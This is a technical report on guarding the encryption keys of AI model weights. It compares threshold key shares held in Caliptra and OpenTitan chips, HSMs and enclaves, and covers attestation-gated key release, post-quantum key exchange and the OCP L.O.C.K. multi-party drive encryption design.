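The real times would probably be longer, because moving data in and out of the engine also takes time. According to CHIPS Alliance's figures for another engine, SHA-512, hashing 128 KiB takes 44 microseconds when hardware supplies the data but 2,538 microseconds when the processor does. If the processor fed the AES engine at the same rate, loading one terabyte would take more than five hours, not counting the time to read out the results. Version 2.1 has a hardware path that moves data through the AES engine, which should avoid much of this delay.

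An ordinary server processor has built-in AES instructions and can decrypt the file in minutes. CHIPS Alliance's main specification limits Caliptra to services that help power on a system or start a task, and doesn't require it to encrypt data at high speed. A chip of this kind can therefore help unlock a model only by sending a share, a key or a result from which the recipient can calculate the key.

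### Storing a share and erasing the old one

Caliptra loses the contents of its vault and memory when the power goes off. CHIPS Alliance (2025) explains in its specification for encrypted drives that Caliptra has no direct access to rewritable storage, which it would need for a counter that survives a power cut. For the same reason, Caliptra cannot preserve a key share through a power cut on its own. It can encrypt the share, but other firmware on the host chip has to store the encrypted copy and return it after a restart.

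Encryption can reveal whether someone has altered the copy, but not whether it is out of date. In the earlier refresh example, holder 3's share changed from 9 to 13. If holder 3 is a Caliptra block, a thief who copied the encrypted file before the refresh can put it back afterward. Caliptra will decrypt it because nothing in its memory shows that a newer share exists.

The replay alone doesn't give the thief the share. But if the thief controls a recipient that Caliptra accepts, Caliptra will send that recipient its old share, 9. If the thief also has holder 1's old share, 16, the two shares give the secret, 11, so the replay defeats the refresh. CHIPS Alliance doesn't discuss key shares in this context, so this attack is an inference from the lack of storage.

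Fuses could partly solve this. Caliptra already uses them to block old firmware by refusing to start any image whose security version number is below the one recorded in the fuses. A share holder could number its shares in the same way, but each increase would permanently use up fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 steps in the firmware counter and expects owners to use them sparingly.

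Destroying the wrapping key would erase an old share more thoroughly, because it would make every copy of the encrypted file useless. The version of Caliptra for encrypted drives supports this with 4 to 16 slots of one-time fuses. Each slot holds a random number that contributes to the drive's keys, and the drive destroys the number by burning every fuse in the slot. If a holder used a new slot for each refresh, 16 slots would last less than four months with weekly refreshes, or 16 years with yearly ones.

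The developer could also resend Caliptra's share after every restart. In the drive design, Caliptra generates new keys for receiving secrets each time it starts, so an attacker can't replay an old delivery. But another device would have to store the share between restarts, which would make that device the long-term holder.

Earl Grey can avoid the replay problem by keeping the share in its own flash. After a refresh, the firmware would write the new share, check it and erase the old one. An attacker who controls the host computer couldn't restore the old share unless the firmware had a command for that or had exported an encrypted copy. This is an inference from the design, since OpenTitan doesn't supply a program for holding shares. The developer would have to write one and make sure that a power cut during a refresh couldn't leave the chip with both shares or neither.

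### Counting requests

Limiting requests restricts what an attacker can do with a stolen login or a compromised recipient. For example, if each holder answers at most ten requests a day, an unusual burst of requests will fail and may alert the developer.

Caliptra can keep such a count in memory, but a power cut resets it. An attacker who can restart the machine could make ten requests, restart it and make ten more. Storing an encrypted count on the host doesn't help, because the attacker can put back an earlier copy, as they can with a share. Burning one fuse per request would work only for a very small number of requests. Caliptra could instead ask an outside server to approve and count each request, but the developer would then have to trust that server too.

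Earl Grey could keep the count in flash, where it would survive a restart. The firmware should record each request before answering it, since an attacker could otherwise cut the power between the two steps and get an answer the chip never counted. Flash cells wear out after many erasures, but a share holder answers few requests, because a recipient needs only one answer from it to load a model.

### Computing a partial decryption in Caliptra

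Caliptra's ECDH engine can multiply a point by a share. However, CHIPS Alliance explains that when an ECDH or ML-KEM calculation uses a key from the vault, the result must go back into the vault. This rule is meant to make side-channel attacks harder. Caliptra therefore can't use a share in the vault to produce a partial decryption and send it to a recipient.

Firmware can read the result if it supplies the share from its own memory, but the share then loses the vault's protection. The designers of the drive extension kept their ECDH and ML-KEM private keys in firmware memory because they needed the results for further steps that the vault didn't support. A developer who wants elliptic-curve partial decryptions from Caliptra would have to do the same with the share. An attacker who took over the firmware could then copy the share and use it elsewhere, even after the owner had repaired the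 chip.

Caliptra's ECDH operation also outputs only the x coordinate of the point it calculates, not the y coordinate. Each x belongs to two points, one the negative of the other, so the recipient doesn't know which of them the holder calculated. In the earlier example, holder 1 calculates 16R and holder 3 calculates 9R, which combine to give 11R. If the recipient picks the wrong sign for 9R, it gets 10 × 16R − 8 × 9R = 88R, which is the same point as 3R. The recipient can try both possibilities and see which one unwraps the weight key. The number of possibilities doubles with each extra holder, but a threshold of three gives only four.

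An ML-KEM engine can't do part of a decryption with only a share of the key. The engine checks its result by repeating the encryption and comparing the two ciphertexts. With only a share, this check would fail and the engine would return a random-looking value. Splitting ML-KEM decryption among several holders therefore requires a special protocol.

AES is more promising, because firmware can read some of its results even when the key is in the vault. The drive extension relies on this for CMAC, which uses AES to turn a key and a message into a 16-byte result. The hardware specification states the return rule as though it covered every engine, but the drive design depends on AES being an exception.

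A developer could build a different kind of threshold system on CMAC. Each holder's Caliptra block would keep its own secret in the vault and use it to compute the CMAC of a model's name. For a 2-of-3 threshold, the developer would collect the results in advance, combine each pair of holders' results into a key, and wrap a copy of the weight key with each of the three keys. A recipient with the results from any two holders could then open that model but no other. Each holder would compute two CMACs per model, because one CMAC is only 128 bits long.

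In this arrangement, an attacker who took over the firmware could obtain results for any model while in control but couldn't copy the secret. If Caliptra derived the secret from its fuses at each start, the host would have no encrypted share to replay. However, each time the holders refreshed their secrets, they would use up fuses, and the developer would have to collect new results for every model. CHIPS Alliance doesn't propose this use of CMAC. Using CMAC this way would require new firmware signed by the chip's manufacturer, but the project intends companies to use its firmware unmodified.

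Newer releases don't remove the limit on ECDH and ML-KEM. Version 2.1, the latest on CHIPS Alliance's release list, adds one way for a key to leave the vault, but only from slot 23 and only to an address fixed before the chip finishes starting. That address is meant for a drive's encryption engine, and the path can't encrypt a result for a remote recipient. A revised draft of the drive specification still gives the return rule as the reason for keeping private keys in firmware memory. The draft says the hardware does not "presently" support some of the missing functions, so a later version could add them.

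### Computing a partial decryption in Earl Grey

OpenTitan's library has no equivalent of Caliptra's return rule. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* documents an ECDH function that takes a private key and returns the shared secret to the calling program. The secret is blinded, or masked with random numbers to make side-channel attacks harder, but the program can remove the mask, encrypt the secret for the recipient and send it.

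The private key in this calculation can come from the key manager. The library's key-generation function for P-256, another standard curve, loads such a key directly into the engine. Earl Grey could therefore apparently compute a partial decryption from a hardware-protected key and then release the result, which Caliptra can't do.

The key manager cannot store a chosen share, but chips can still jointly control the weight key using private keys they derive themselves. Suppose there are three such chips. The developer adds the public keys of chips 1 and 2 and wraps the weight key to the sum. A recipient unwraps it by getting a partial decryption from each chip and adding the two together. Repeating this for the other two pairs gives a 2-of-3 threshold without Shamir shares. The developer must check that each public key comes from a genuine chip, because an attacker could otherwise submit a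 false key chosen to cancel out the other chip's key.

As with XOR splits, this becomes unwieldy with many holders, and the developer would then need Shamir shares. Earl Grey's firmware would have to decrypt its share from flash and pass it to OTBN, so the share would pass through firmware memory, as in Caliptra. Earl Grey would still have the advantages of its own storage and a programmable processor, which could return both coordinates of the point. An elliptic-curve scheme that combined Caliptra and Earl Grey would have to use P-384, the only curve Caliptra's engine supports.

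## Releasing a key share under attestation, compared with a hardware security module

With suitable firmware, Earl Grey and Caliptra could each store a key share and compute with it, but this doesn't help if a thief can get the chip to respond to requests. Before releasing anything, a holder needs good evidence that the requesting machine runs software the developer has approved, and it has to encrypt its response so that only that machine can read it. HSMs have the same problem because their makers mostly designed them to recognize a person or client program by a password, card or certificate, which provides little evidence of what software a remote machine is running.

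### The parties to a release

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary for such exchanges. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9334. In one of its use cases, which closely resembles the running example, a manufacturer distributes an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation.

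In the terms of RFC 9334, the recipient is the attester because it produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with a policy and reports the result. Each share holder is a relying party because it acts on that result. Beforehand, an endorser, usually the processor's maker, vouches for the key that signs the evidence, and a reference value provider lists the fingerprints of approved software. Here the developer provides that list and also writes the policies. One machine can play several roles, so a share holder may be its own verifier.

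### One release, step by step

Suppose that the recipient in the running example asks holder 1, the OpenTitan chip, and holder 3, the HSM.

1. **Enrolment.** Before any release, the developer checks that each holder is a genuine device with approved firmware, records its public key and sends it a share encrypted to that key. The developer also gives each holder the rules for releasing the share.
2. **Challenge.** The recipient starts up, creates a new pair of encryption keys in its protected memory and asks for the two shares. Each holder replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
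3. **Evidence.** For each holder, the recipient hashes together the nonce, its new public key, the model's name and the holder's name. Its processor signs this hash along with the fingerprints of the software that the machine started.
4. **Checking.** The verifier checks the signature, the certificates behind it, the fingerprints and the version of the processor's firmware. It also recalculates the hash from the nonce and the public key.
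5. **Sealing.** The holder records the request, encrypts its share to the recipient's public key and sends it.
6. **Combination.** The recipient decrypts both shares, reconstructs the weight key, decrypts the model and erases the key and the shares.
7. **Logging.** The developer collects the holders' records and compares them with its own list of machines it has started. A release that matches no planned start is a sign of theft.

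With threshold decryption, the holders would send partial decryptions in step 5, and the other steps would stay much the same.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a working version of this exchange for a single undivided key. The key protects a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a public model to a particular task. It is released to a confidential virtual machine running on Intel TDX. The machine's signed hash covers a 32-byte nonce, the public key of the encrypted connection, a session number, the workload's identity and the startup log. It also covers the role of the party asking, so nobody can pass off evidence meant for a user as evidence meant for the adapter's owner.

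### Replay, borrowed evidence and eavesdropping

A thief could record the recipient's evidence on Monday, restart the machine with altered software on Tuesday and present Monday's evidence again. The nonce stops this replay, because Monday's signed hash doesn't contain Tuesday's nonce.

The thief could also forward Tuesday's nonce to an honest recipient and present that recipient's evidence, which would be genuine and fresh. Binding the encryption key into the evidence prevents this. If the thief substitutes another public key, it won't match the hash in the evidence, and if the thief leaves the honest machine's key in place, the holder encrypts the share to that machine and the thief can't decrypt it. The encryption also protects the share from anyone listening on the network and from the firmware that carries messages to and from a Caliptra block.

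This reasoning assumes that the approved program creates its own key and never has the processor sign a hash that an outsider supplies. If the program signed such hashes this way, a thief could attach their own key to a genuine machine's evidence. The evidence would still look valid, so the developer has to catch this mistake by reviewing the program before approving it.

A valid certificate also proves only that a processor is genuine, not that the developer owns or rents it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A thief could buy the same kind of server as the recipient, run the approved software on it and attack the hardware at leisure. Researchers have forged attestation evidence after this kind of attack. The policy should therefore list the individual machines that may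 receive a share.

The recipient also needs to check that the decrypted model is the right one. A key that opens the file doesn't prove this, because anyone can invent a key, split it and encrypt a different model under it. Li and colleagues' program compares the decrypted adapter with an approved identity before using it.

### A genuine holder and a deserving recipient

At enrolment, the holder proves to the developer that it is a genuine chip, and at release, the recipient proves to the holder that it should get the share. Caliptra and OpenTitan support attestation at enrolment well because signing statements about their own firmware is one of their main functions, but being able to sign these statements doesn't enable a chip to evaluate a recipient's statement.

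Google Cloud describes enrolling Titan chips at scale through an automated process in a secure room with no people in it. Each new chip generates its own secret and burns it into fuses, and only the matching public key leaves the chip. A second Titan chip signs a record of that public key, and Google stores the record in a registry. When a server joins Google's network, other systems look up its chip in the registry. The chips also attest to the security version of their firmware, so Google can distinguish a repaired chip from a vulnerable one. A developer could use the same information at each refresh to exclude any holder that still has old firmware.

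Most developers don't control the factory, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's certificates or build their own registry as chips arrive. A mistake at this stage gives a thief one share, but a mistake at release can be worse because a false recipient that satisfies one holder can usually satisfy the others and collect enough shares to rebuild the key.

### Who checks the recipient

A small chip with elliptic-curve hardware can easily check one signature, but the recipient has a processor and several GPUs, each of which may produce its own evidence. RFC 9334 calls this a composite device, in which a lead component gathers evidence from the rest. The holder would have to read each format, follow each certificate chain back to a manufacturer and check for revoked certificates. It would also need new reference values whenever the developer updated the recipient's software.

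A nonce proves that the evidence is fresh, but not that a revocation list is, because the manufacturer signs the list in advance for everyone. An attacker who controls the holder's network connection could keep supplying an old list from before the manufacturer revoked a stolen key. To reject the old list, the holder needs the current date, and Birkholz and colleagues note that even many enclaves have no trusted clock. The holder could send a nonce to a time server and get back a signed date, but then it would have to trust that server. An attacker could also replay an old policy to a Caliptra block, because the block loses its record of newer policies when the power is cut.

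Alternatively, an outside verifier can check the recipient's evidence. The holder then stores the verifier's public key and checks one signature on a short result. RFC 9334 describes two ways to do this. In the background-check model, the holder forwards the recipient's evidence to the verifier. In the passport model, the recipient gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each holder. The passport model avoids repeated checks, but the recipient may have changed since the verifier issued the result. The holder should therefore require a short expiry time and a new signature from the recipient over the holder's own nonce.

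Either way, the verifier becomes the target. Anyone who steals its signing key, changes its policy or adds a fingerprint to its reference values can approve any machine. The table adds verifiers to the earlier risk calculation for a 2-of-3 set. It assumes that each verifier, like each holder, has an illustrative 0.05 chance of being broken in a year, and that a false approval is enough to make a holder release its share.

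| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the key |
|---|---|
| Three holders with no verifier to attack | 0.007 |
| Three holders that obey the same verifier | 0.057 |
| Three holders, each with its own verifier | 0.027 |
| Three holders that each require approval from two of the same three verifiers | 0.014 |

A single shared verifier removes nearly all the benefit of splitting the key. Requiring approval from two verifiers restores much of it, and the holder only has to check one more signature. These figures exclude failures that the verifiers have in common. For example, if a thief can forge the processor's evidence, all three verifiers will approve it even if they are honest.

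The holder can also ask the verifier to prove what software it is running. The holder must then check that evidence itself, but the verifier can be a small program that rarely changes, so the holder may need to recognize only one fingerprint rather than keep up with the constantly changing software of a GPU server.

Using a verifier also requires hard policy decisions. Li and colleagues wrote a strict policy that accepted only machines whose firmware and security components Intel rated as up to date. Their cloud machine reported that it was out of date, so they relaxed this rule for their experiments but still checked signatures, revocation and debugging settings. A developer in the same position would have to choose between refusing to run the model and releasing the key to a machine with outdated protection. It is better to make that choice before an outage, when nobody is pressing for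 an exception.

### Keylime's split key

Keylime, a 2016 system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used a split key for cloud computers. Each computer had a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores and signs fingerprints of the startup software. The cloud customer XORed the key with a random string, V, to get U. The customer sent U to the computer and V to a verifier, which released V only after the TPM's evidence passed its checks. The computer then combined U and V to recover the key and decrypt its startup data.

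Because the key was split, the verifier never had all of it. A dishonest verifier could send V to a machine with bad software, but V was useless without U. U and V were both sent encrypted to a key that the TPM's evidence covered, so this part closely resembles steps 3 to 5 above.

Keylime is a useful precedent for conditional release, but it doesn't show that a small chip can hold a key share well. Ordinary computers held the two pieces of the key, while the TPM was in the receiving machine and proved what software that machine had booted. If Caliptra or OpenTitan held a share, it would be on the releasing side and would need a way to check the recipient.

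### Startup evidence and later changes

Most attestation evidence describes what a machine loaded when it started. Google's Titan chip, for example, sits between a processor and the memory that stores its startup firmware, so it can read every byte before the processor does.

Suppose a recipient starts correctly on Monday, and an attacker exploits a bug in its inference program on Wednesday. On Thursday, a holder sends a fresh nonce and gets back newly signed evidence. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements were taken on Monday, before the attack. If the inference program can request key shares, the attacker can now request them too.

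Files can also change after startup. A program might check a weight file's fingerprint and then ask a library to open the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file after the check but before the library opens it, the library loads an unchecked file. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving the library the same bytes in memory that the program has just checked. A read-only disk image would also work. To further limit what an attacker can do, they remove interactive consoles, run the program without administrator rights and restrict changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

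Tests on TDX hardware included one modified program that still reported its old name and one change to the startup settings. The checks caught both before either party released a secret, which supports the claim that startup evidence can expose altered software. The tests didn't cover an attacker who breaks into approved software while it is running, and the design leaves side channels out of scope.

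A developer can limit what such an attacker gains. TDX and TPMs have measurement registers that software can add to but can't reset without a restart. The recipient's startup program could request the shares, add a marker to one of these registers, and only then accept network traffic from users. Any later evidence would contain the marker, and the holders would refuse it. An attacker who broke in after startup would have to restart the machine to get another release, and the restart would remove the attacker's software unless it could survive the startup checks.

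Keylime repeated its checks while the machine was running and could alert other machines when a check failed. This can block further releases of key shares and cut off a compromised machine, but it can't undo an earlier release.

### Comparing the three kinds of holder

Ethereum's IPTF, a task force that advises institutions on privacy technology, describes how to use an enclave as a key manager. The enclave stores the key, checks each request against a policy and refuses requests over a set limit. The design is for signing financial transactions, but the holder of a model key share would need most of the same functions. The table compares this design with the chips and with a typical HSM, though HSM features vary by manufacturer.

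| | Root of trust | Enclave | HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable policy | Needs new signed firmware | Any program the developer writes | Set menu of rules; some models run custom code |
| Several-person authorisation | Developer must add it | Program can require several signatures | Commonly built in, often with smart cards |
| Request limits | Earl Grey can keep a lasting count; Caliptra's resets | Flexible, but the host may restore an old count | Lasting counts possible; controls vary |
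| Audit log | Little room; must send entries elsewhere | Can sign entries and publish their fingerprints | Commonly built in |
| Backup | Developer must keep or reissue the share | Encrypted file on the host, with a recovery plan | Encrypted transfer to another module |
| Tamper response | Some on-chip defenses; no protective casing | Memory encryption; usually no response to opening the server | Many models erase keys when sensors detect tampering |
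| Certification | Depends on the finished chip and firmware | Often covers only some components | Often FIPS 140 Level 3 |
| Cost | Low per chip; high for custom firmware | Server rental plus software work | Often tens of thousands of dollars to buy |
| Independence of supplier | Open design, but the maker controls signed firmware | Depends on the processor maker | Separate makers, but usually closed designs |

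The HSM is the best of the three at storing a share for years and putting people in control of it. According to Ethereum's IPTF, HSMs remain the baseline for physical tamper resistance, and enclaves complement them. But if an HSM can't check attestation evidence itself, a server in front of it must, and the HSM will carry out commands from anyone who takes over that server's login. The HSM's certificate then doesn't cover the attestation check, which is the most important decision in key release.

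An enclave can make the release decision inside the same boundary that protects the share. Its main weakness as a holder is that it may use the same kind of processor as the recipient, in which case one flaw could expose both. The host can also reset the enclave's limits by restoring an old copy of its stored data, so the developer needs an outside record of the latest state. Ethereum's IPTF recommends dividing important keys among enclaves run by independent parties and using a single enclave mainly for pilots.

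A root of trust costs little where a server already contains one, but somebody has to write, review and sign the firmware. It would make most sense as an additional holder that acts on the decisions of two or more outside verifiers. For a 2-of-3 set, a developer could combine it with an HSM and with an enclave on a different make of processor from the recipient's. Building HSMs into servers, as Azure does, may eventually make them cheaper to add as holders.

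Requiring several people to approve every release would be slow if recipients often restart. The developer could instead require several people to approve each change to the policy or the reference values, and let the devices handle individual releases. Google similarly keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline HSM that requires a quorum to operate.

### Encrypting the share in transit

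In step 5, the holder and the recipient must agree on an encryption key over a network, which has usually been done with elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

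Three days earlier, a joint statement from the NSA, the US agency that protects classified networks, and two other government offices had also mentioned discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are involved. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than expected, and that P-384 and RSA might remain usable for a while. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the agency already preferred P-384 and longer RSA keys in earlier guidance, so it would recommend them with or without a new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays security expert Bruce Schneier's report that an unnamed source says P-256 has been broken.

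None of this shows that P-256 is broken. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. But a developer designing a share holder now has little reason to choose P-256 and good reason not to depend on any elliptic curve alone.

Splitting the key doesn't protect it if all the holders use the same weak key exchange. In the earlier example, an eavesdropper who recorded holder 1 sending 16 and holder 3 sending 9 could decrypt both messages years later and calculate the secret, 11. Refreshing the shares in the meantime wouldn't help, because the secret stays the same.

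ML-KEM alone would address the announced weaknesses, but it is newer and rests on different mathematics, called structured lattices. Anthropic published separate research on lattices in late November. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the company found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. In a combined exchange, the holder and the recipient agree on one secret with P-384 and another with ML-KEM, then hash both secrets and the exchanged messages together to make the encryption key, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods to recover the key.

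The overhead is small. At ML-KEM's highest security level, the recipient's public key and the holder's reply are 1,568 bytes each, and a P-384 point adds about 100 bytes in each direction. These messages fit easily in Caliptra's mailbox, and Caliptra 2.1 and OpenTitan already support both methods.

A better key exchange protects only the delivery. With elliptic-curve threshold decryption, someone who could break the curve could still unwrap the stored weight key without contacting any holder. Sending raw Shamir shares under a combined exchange avoids this weakness but gives up fresh consent. A developer could avoid the weakness and keep fresh consent by wrapping the weight key under two keys in turn, one that the holders control through threshold decryption and one that the recipient rebuilds from raw shares.

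Attestation signatures need replacing as well. Ethereum's IPTF notes that enclave attestation systems, such as Intel's, rely on manufacturers' elliptic-curve signing keys. An attacker who could break those signatures could forge evidence for a false recipient and get the holders to send it their shares, correctly encrypted with ML-KEM. Until processor makers switch to post-quantum signatures, a holder could also require the developer's deployment system to approve the recipient's encryption key with a post-quantum signature. The deployment system must get that key through a channel it already trusts, because a signature based only on the forged evidence would add no protection.

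## Caliptra in encrypted drives, where several parties must consent

The closest published example of a root of trust enforcing multi-party control of a data key is OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), the Caliptra 2.1 extension for self-encrypting drives. Caliptra sits inside the drive and collects a secret from each party, rather than holding a share itself. It uses the secrets together to unlock the drive's key, then sends that key directly to the circuit that decrypts the data.

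### Why cloud companies wanted it

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores under a media encryption key, or media key. Destroying the media key should make the data unreadable. According to the Open Compute Project (OCP 2025), cloud providers generally don't trust drives to do this properly, so they destroy retired drives instead. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), of Google and Microsoft, described several flawed ways of handling media keys, including one that let an attacker extract stored secrets through a debugging port or by disturbing the chip as it ran. They also complained that auditing each maker's design was tedious and that fixing drives already in service was extremely hard.

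L.O.C.K. moves the handling of media keys out of each drive maker's firmware and into Caliptra. Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and CHIPS Alliance included it in the Caliptra 2.1 hardware design of October 2025. OCP reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their storage products. However, the current L.O.C.K. draft, which revises version 1.0 of September 2025, still carries a notice that nobody has implemented the Caliptra firmware for it. The notice may be out of date, but for now L.O.C.K. is better evidence of careful design than of how a working drive behaves.

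### Threat model and non-goals

OCP assumes an attacker with the resources of a nation-state. The attacker may intercept a drive during shipping or steal it from a data center, take its chips apart, and run any firmware on it, even firmware signed with the manufacturer's stolen key. The attacker may also have the full design and any debugging logs from when the drive was in use. By contrast, Caliptra's main threat model excludes an attacker who strips the chip layer by layer.

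L.O.C.K. can plausibly withstand such an attacker because some of the secrets aren't in the drive when it is off. Each extra party has a 256-bit access key, which the drive never stores permanently. A thief who read every fuse and flash cell would still have to get the access keys from the parties. This protection requires at least one such party. L.O.C.K. also allows having none, for compatibility with older systems, in which case the only secret outside the drive may be a user's PIN.

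The design isn't meant to stop someone with physical access from making the drive unusable. It also leaves several jobs to the drive's own firmware, such as deciding who may replace a protection key and which media key belongs to which region of the drive. A bug in that firmware could destroy data even if it didn't expose the media key.

### The key hierarchy

Several keys together protect each media key:

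| Key | Who controls it | Where it is when the drive is off |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection key | The data's owner | On the drive, locked by a PIN, or outside the drive |
| Multi-party protection key, one per extra party | That party, through its access key | On the drive, encrypted |
| Access key, one per extra party | That party | Outside the drive |
| Soft epoch key | The drive's firmware | In flash |
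| Hard epoch key | Caliptra's hardware | Nowhere; Caliptra derives it from fuses at startup |
| Media key | Caliptra | On the drive, encrypted twice, or nowhere if Caliptra derives it |

Caliptra combines the keys with a key derivation function (KDF), which turns several inputs into one new key that reveals nothing useful about them. Simplified, the calculation is:

epoch key = KDF(hard epoch key, soft epoch key)

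media key secret = KDF(epoch key, data protection key, party key 1, party key 2, …)

The media key secret encrypts the media key for storage. If any input is missing or wrong, or the party keys are in the wrong order, Caliptra gets a different secret and can't decrypt the media key. Because the epoch keys are tied to the drive, a thief who had all the other keys but not this particular drive couldn't calculate the secret.

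Each party has an access key and a protection key so that it can change its access key without changing its protection key. When a party replaces its access key, Caliptra decrypts the protection key with the old access key and re-encrypts it with the new one. The media key stays the same, so the drive doesn't have to rewrite any data.

### One unlocking, step by step

Suppose the developer in the running example stores the one-terabyte model on a L.O.C.K. drive in a cloud provider's server and relies on the drive for encryption. The media key then serves as the weight key. The developer and the provider each have an access key, and both must consent.

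1. **Certificate.** Each party gets a certificate from the drive for a public key that Caliptra created at startup. The party checks the chain of signatures leading back to the drive's manufacturer.
2. **Sealing.** The party encrypts its access key to that public key and sends it through the server, which can't read it. L.O.C.K. supports P-384, ML-KEM or a combination of the two for this step.
3. **Enabling.** The drive's firmware gives Caliptra the sealed access key and the party's encrypted protection key. Caliptra opens the access key, uses it with the epoch keys to decrypt the protection key, and encrypts the protection key again under a temporary key in the vault. It returns this "enabled" copy to the drive's firmware and erases the access key.
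4. **Combining.** Once both parties have done this, the drive's firmware sends Caliptra the soft epoch key, the data protection key and the two enabled copies. Caliptra mixes them into the media key secret.
5. **Loading.** Caliptra decrypts the media key into slot 23 of the vault. Its hardware copies the key from there straight to the drive's encryption engine.
6. **Reading.** The engine decrypts the model as the server reads it.

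*OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) shows that steps 4 and 5 take four commands when there are two parties: one to start the secret, two to mix in the protection keys and one to load the media key. The drive's firmware issues all four commands but never receives the media key.

The two parties don't have to be online at the same time, because the drive can keep the first party's enabled copy until the second party responds. Once both have consented, the server can read the model any number of times until the drive loses power. The temporary key is then lost, and both parties must consent again. A party that withdraws consent before then depends on the drive's firmware to discard the enabled copy. Firmware under an attacker's control could presumably keep the copy and continue using it until the drive lost power.

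### Who vouches for the public key

Step 1 has changed since version 1.0. In the October 2025 design that Halvorsen and colleagues presented, Caliptra signed the certificate with its own runtime key. A draft that CHIPS Alliance hosted in February 2026 still listed a Caliptra command for this. In the current OCP draft, Caliptra supplies only the public key. The drive's firmware writes the certificate and signs it through DPE, a Caliptra service that gives other firmware on the chip signing keys tied to that firmware's fingerprint.

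A party therefore has to check the fingerprint of the drive's firmware as well as Caliptra's. That may not be enough, because startup evidence doesn't reveal a later break-in. An attacker who took over the drive's firmware while it was running could apparently put their own public key in a valid-looking certificate and read any access key that a party sealed to that public key. The access key alone wouldn't reveal the media key, but the attacker could use it to consent in that party's place whenever they controlled the drive.

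### Hiding the media key from Caliptra's firmware

L.O.C.K. also aims to protect a stored media key from an attacker who has taken over Caliptra's firmware. Ordinary encryption under the media key secret would not be enough, because the cipher mode, AES-GCM, XORs the data with a generated stream of bits, which makes encrypting and decrypting the same operation. If the key is 1011 and the stream is 0110, the stored value is 1101, and encrypting 1101 with the same stream gives 1011 again. Caliptra normally sends a decrypted media key to the vault but returns encrypted data to firmware, so malicious firmware could have the engine encrypt the stored value and get back the plain media key.

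The designers added an inner layer of encryption in a different mode, AES-ECB, in which the hardware can distinguish encryption from decryption. This layer uses the media key deobfuscation key, or MDK. The hardware sends everything it decrypts with the MDK to the vault, and it lets a media key into slot 23 only this way. Caliptra's permanent startup code derives the MDK from secrets that later firmware can't access, so malicious firmware can't make another copy of it in a slot with looser rules.

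This protection has a gap when a random media key is first created. Caliptra has no direct connection between its random-number generator and its AES engine, so firmware has to read the new key and pass it on for encryption. An attacker who controls the firmware at that moment can copy the key. L.O.C.K. also lets Caliptra calculate the media key from the media key secret instead. Firmware handles an intermediate value, but the final step is a decryption with the MDK, and the result goes directly to the vault. This method seems preferable for a valuable model.

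Caliptra's firmware can also read the data protection key, the soft epoch key, the parties' access keys and their decrypted protection keys. It gets the first two from the drive's firmware. It can read the access keys because the vault's return rule means Caliptra must keep the private keys that decrypt them in firmware memory. It can read the protection keys because Caliptra must re-encrypt a protection key whenever a party changes its access key, and the AES engine can't encrypt a key that is in the vault. So L.O.C.K. protects the media key better than the secrets that authorize its use. An attacker who briefly controlled Caliptra's firmware could collect the access keys and use them later, but only with the same drive.

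### Erasing a drive by burning fuses

Destroying either epoch key makes every media key on the drive unrecoverable. The drive can replace the soft epoch key as often as necessary, but flash can retain traces of old data that a well-equipped laboratory might recover. The hard epoch key depends on a random number in one of the drive's one-time fuse slots, and that number is much harder to read after the drive burns the slot. Even if a laboratory then recovered the old soft epoch key, it would still lack the hard one.

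After an erasure, Caliptra can sign a statement that gives the state of both keys and includes a nonce from the owner. Caliptra detects the hard key's state directly but relies on the drive's firmware to report the soft key's state, so the statement is better evidence of erasure for the hard key. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, is still developing the statement's format.

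After a drive has burned all its slots, its owner can permanently switch it to a mode that uses zeros in place of the random number. The drive still works, but any later erasure depends on the soft key in flash. A developer who rents storage could ask for a signed statement confirming a hard erasure when the contract ends. The statement would show that the drive can no longer decrypt the model, but not that nobody copied the model while the drive was unlocked.

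### The matching standard for hosts

L.O.C.K. defines what happens inside the drive, but the parties also need a common way to send their keys to the drive. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), published on April 27, provides one. It extends Opal, a widely used standard for self-encrypting drives, and grew out of the work on L.O.C.K. Each party has an "access condition" that is either enabled or disabled. The drive can use the media key only when all its access conditions are enabled and someone with the usual Opal credentials has unlocked the data.

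The main use that the Trusted Computing Group describes resembles the running example. A cloud provider gives a tenant control of one access condition. When the tenant's virtual machine stops, the provider can disable the condition without knowing the tenant's access key, but only someone with that key can enable it again.

The message that enables a condition contains no nonce from the drive, so a server that recorded the tenant's message could apparently resend it after the provider had disabled access, as long as the drive still had the same key pair. Replacing the key pair, which the standard allows at any time, would prevent this.

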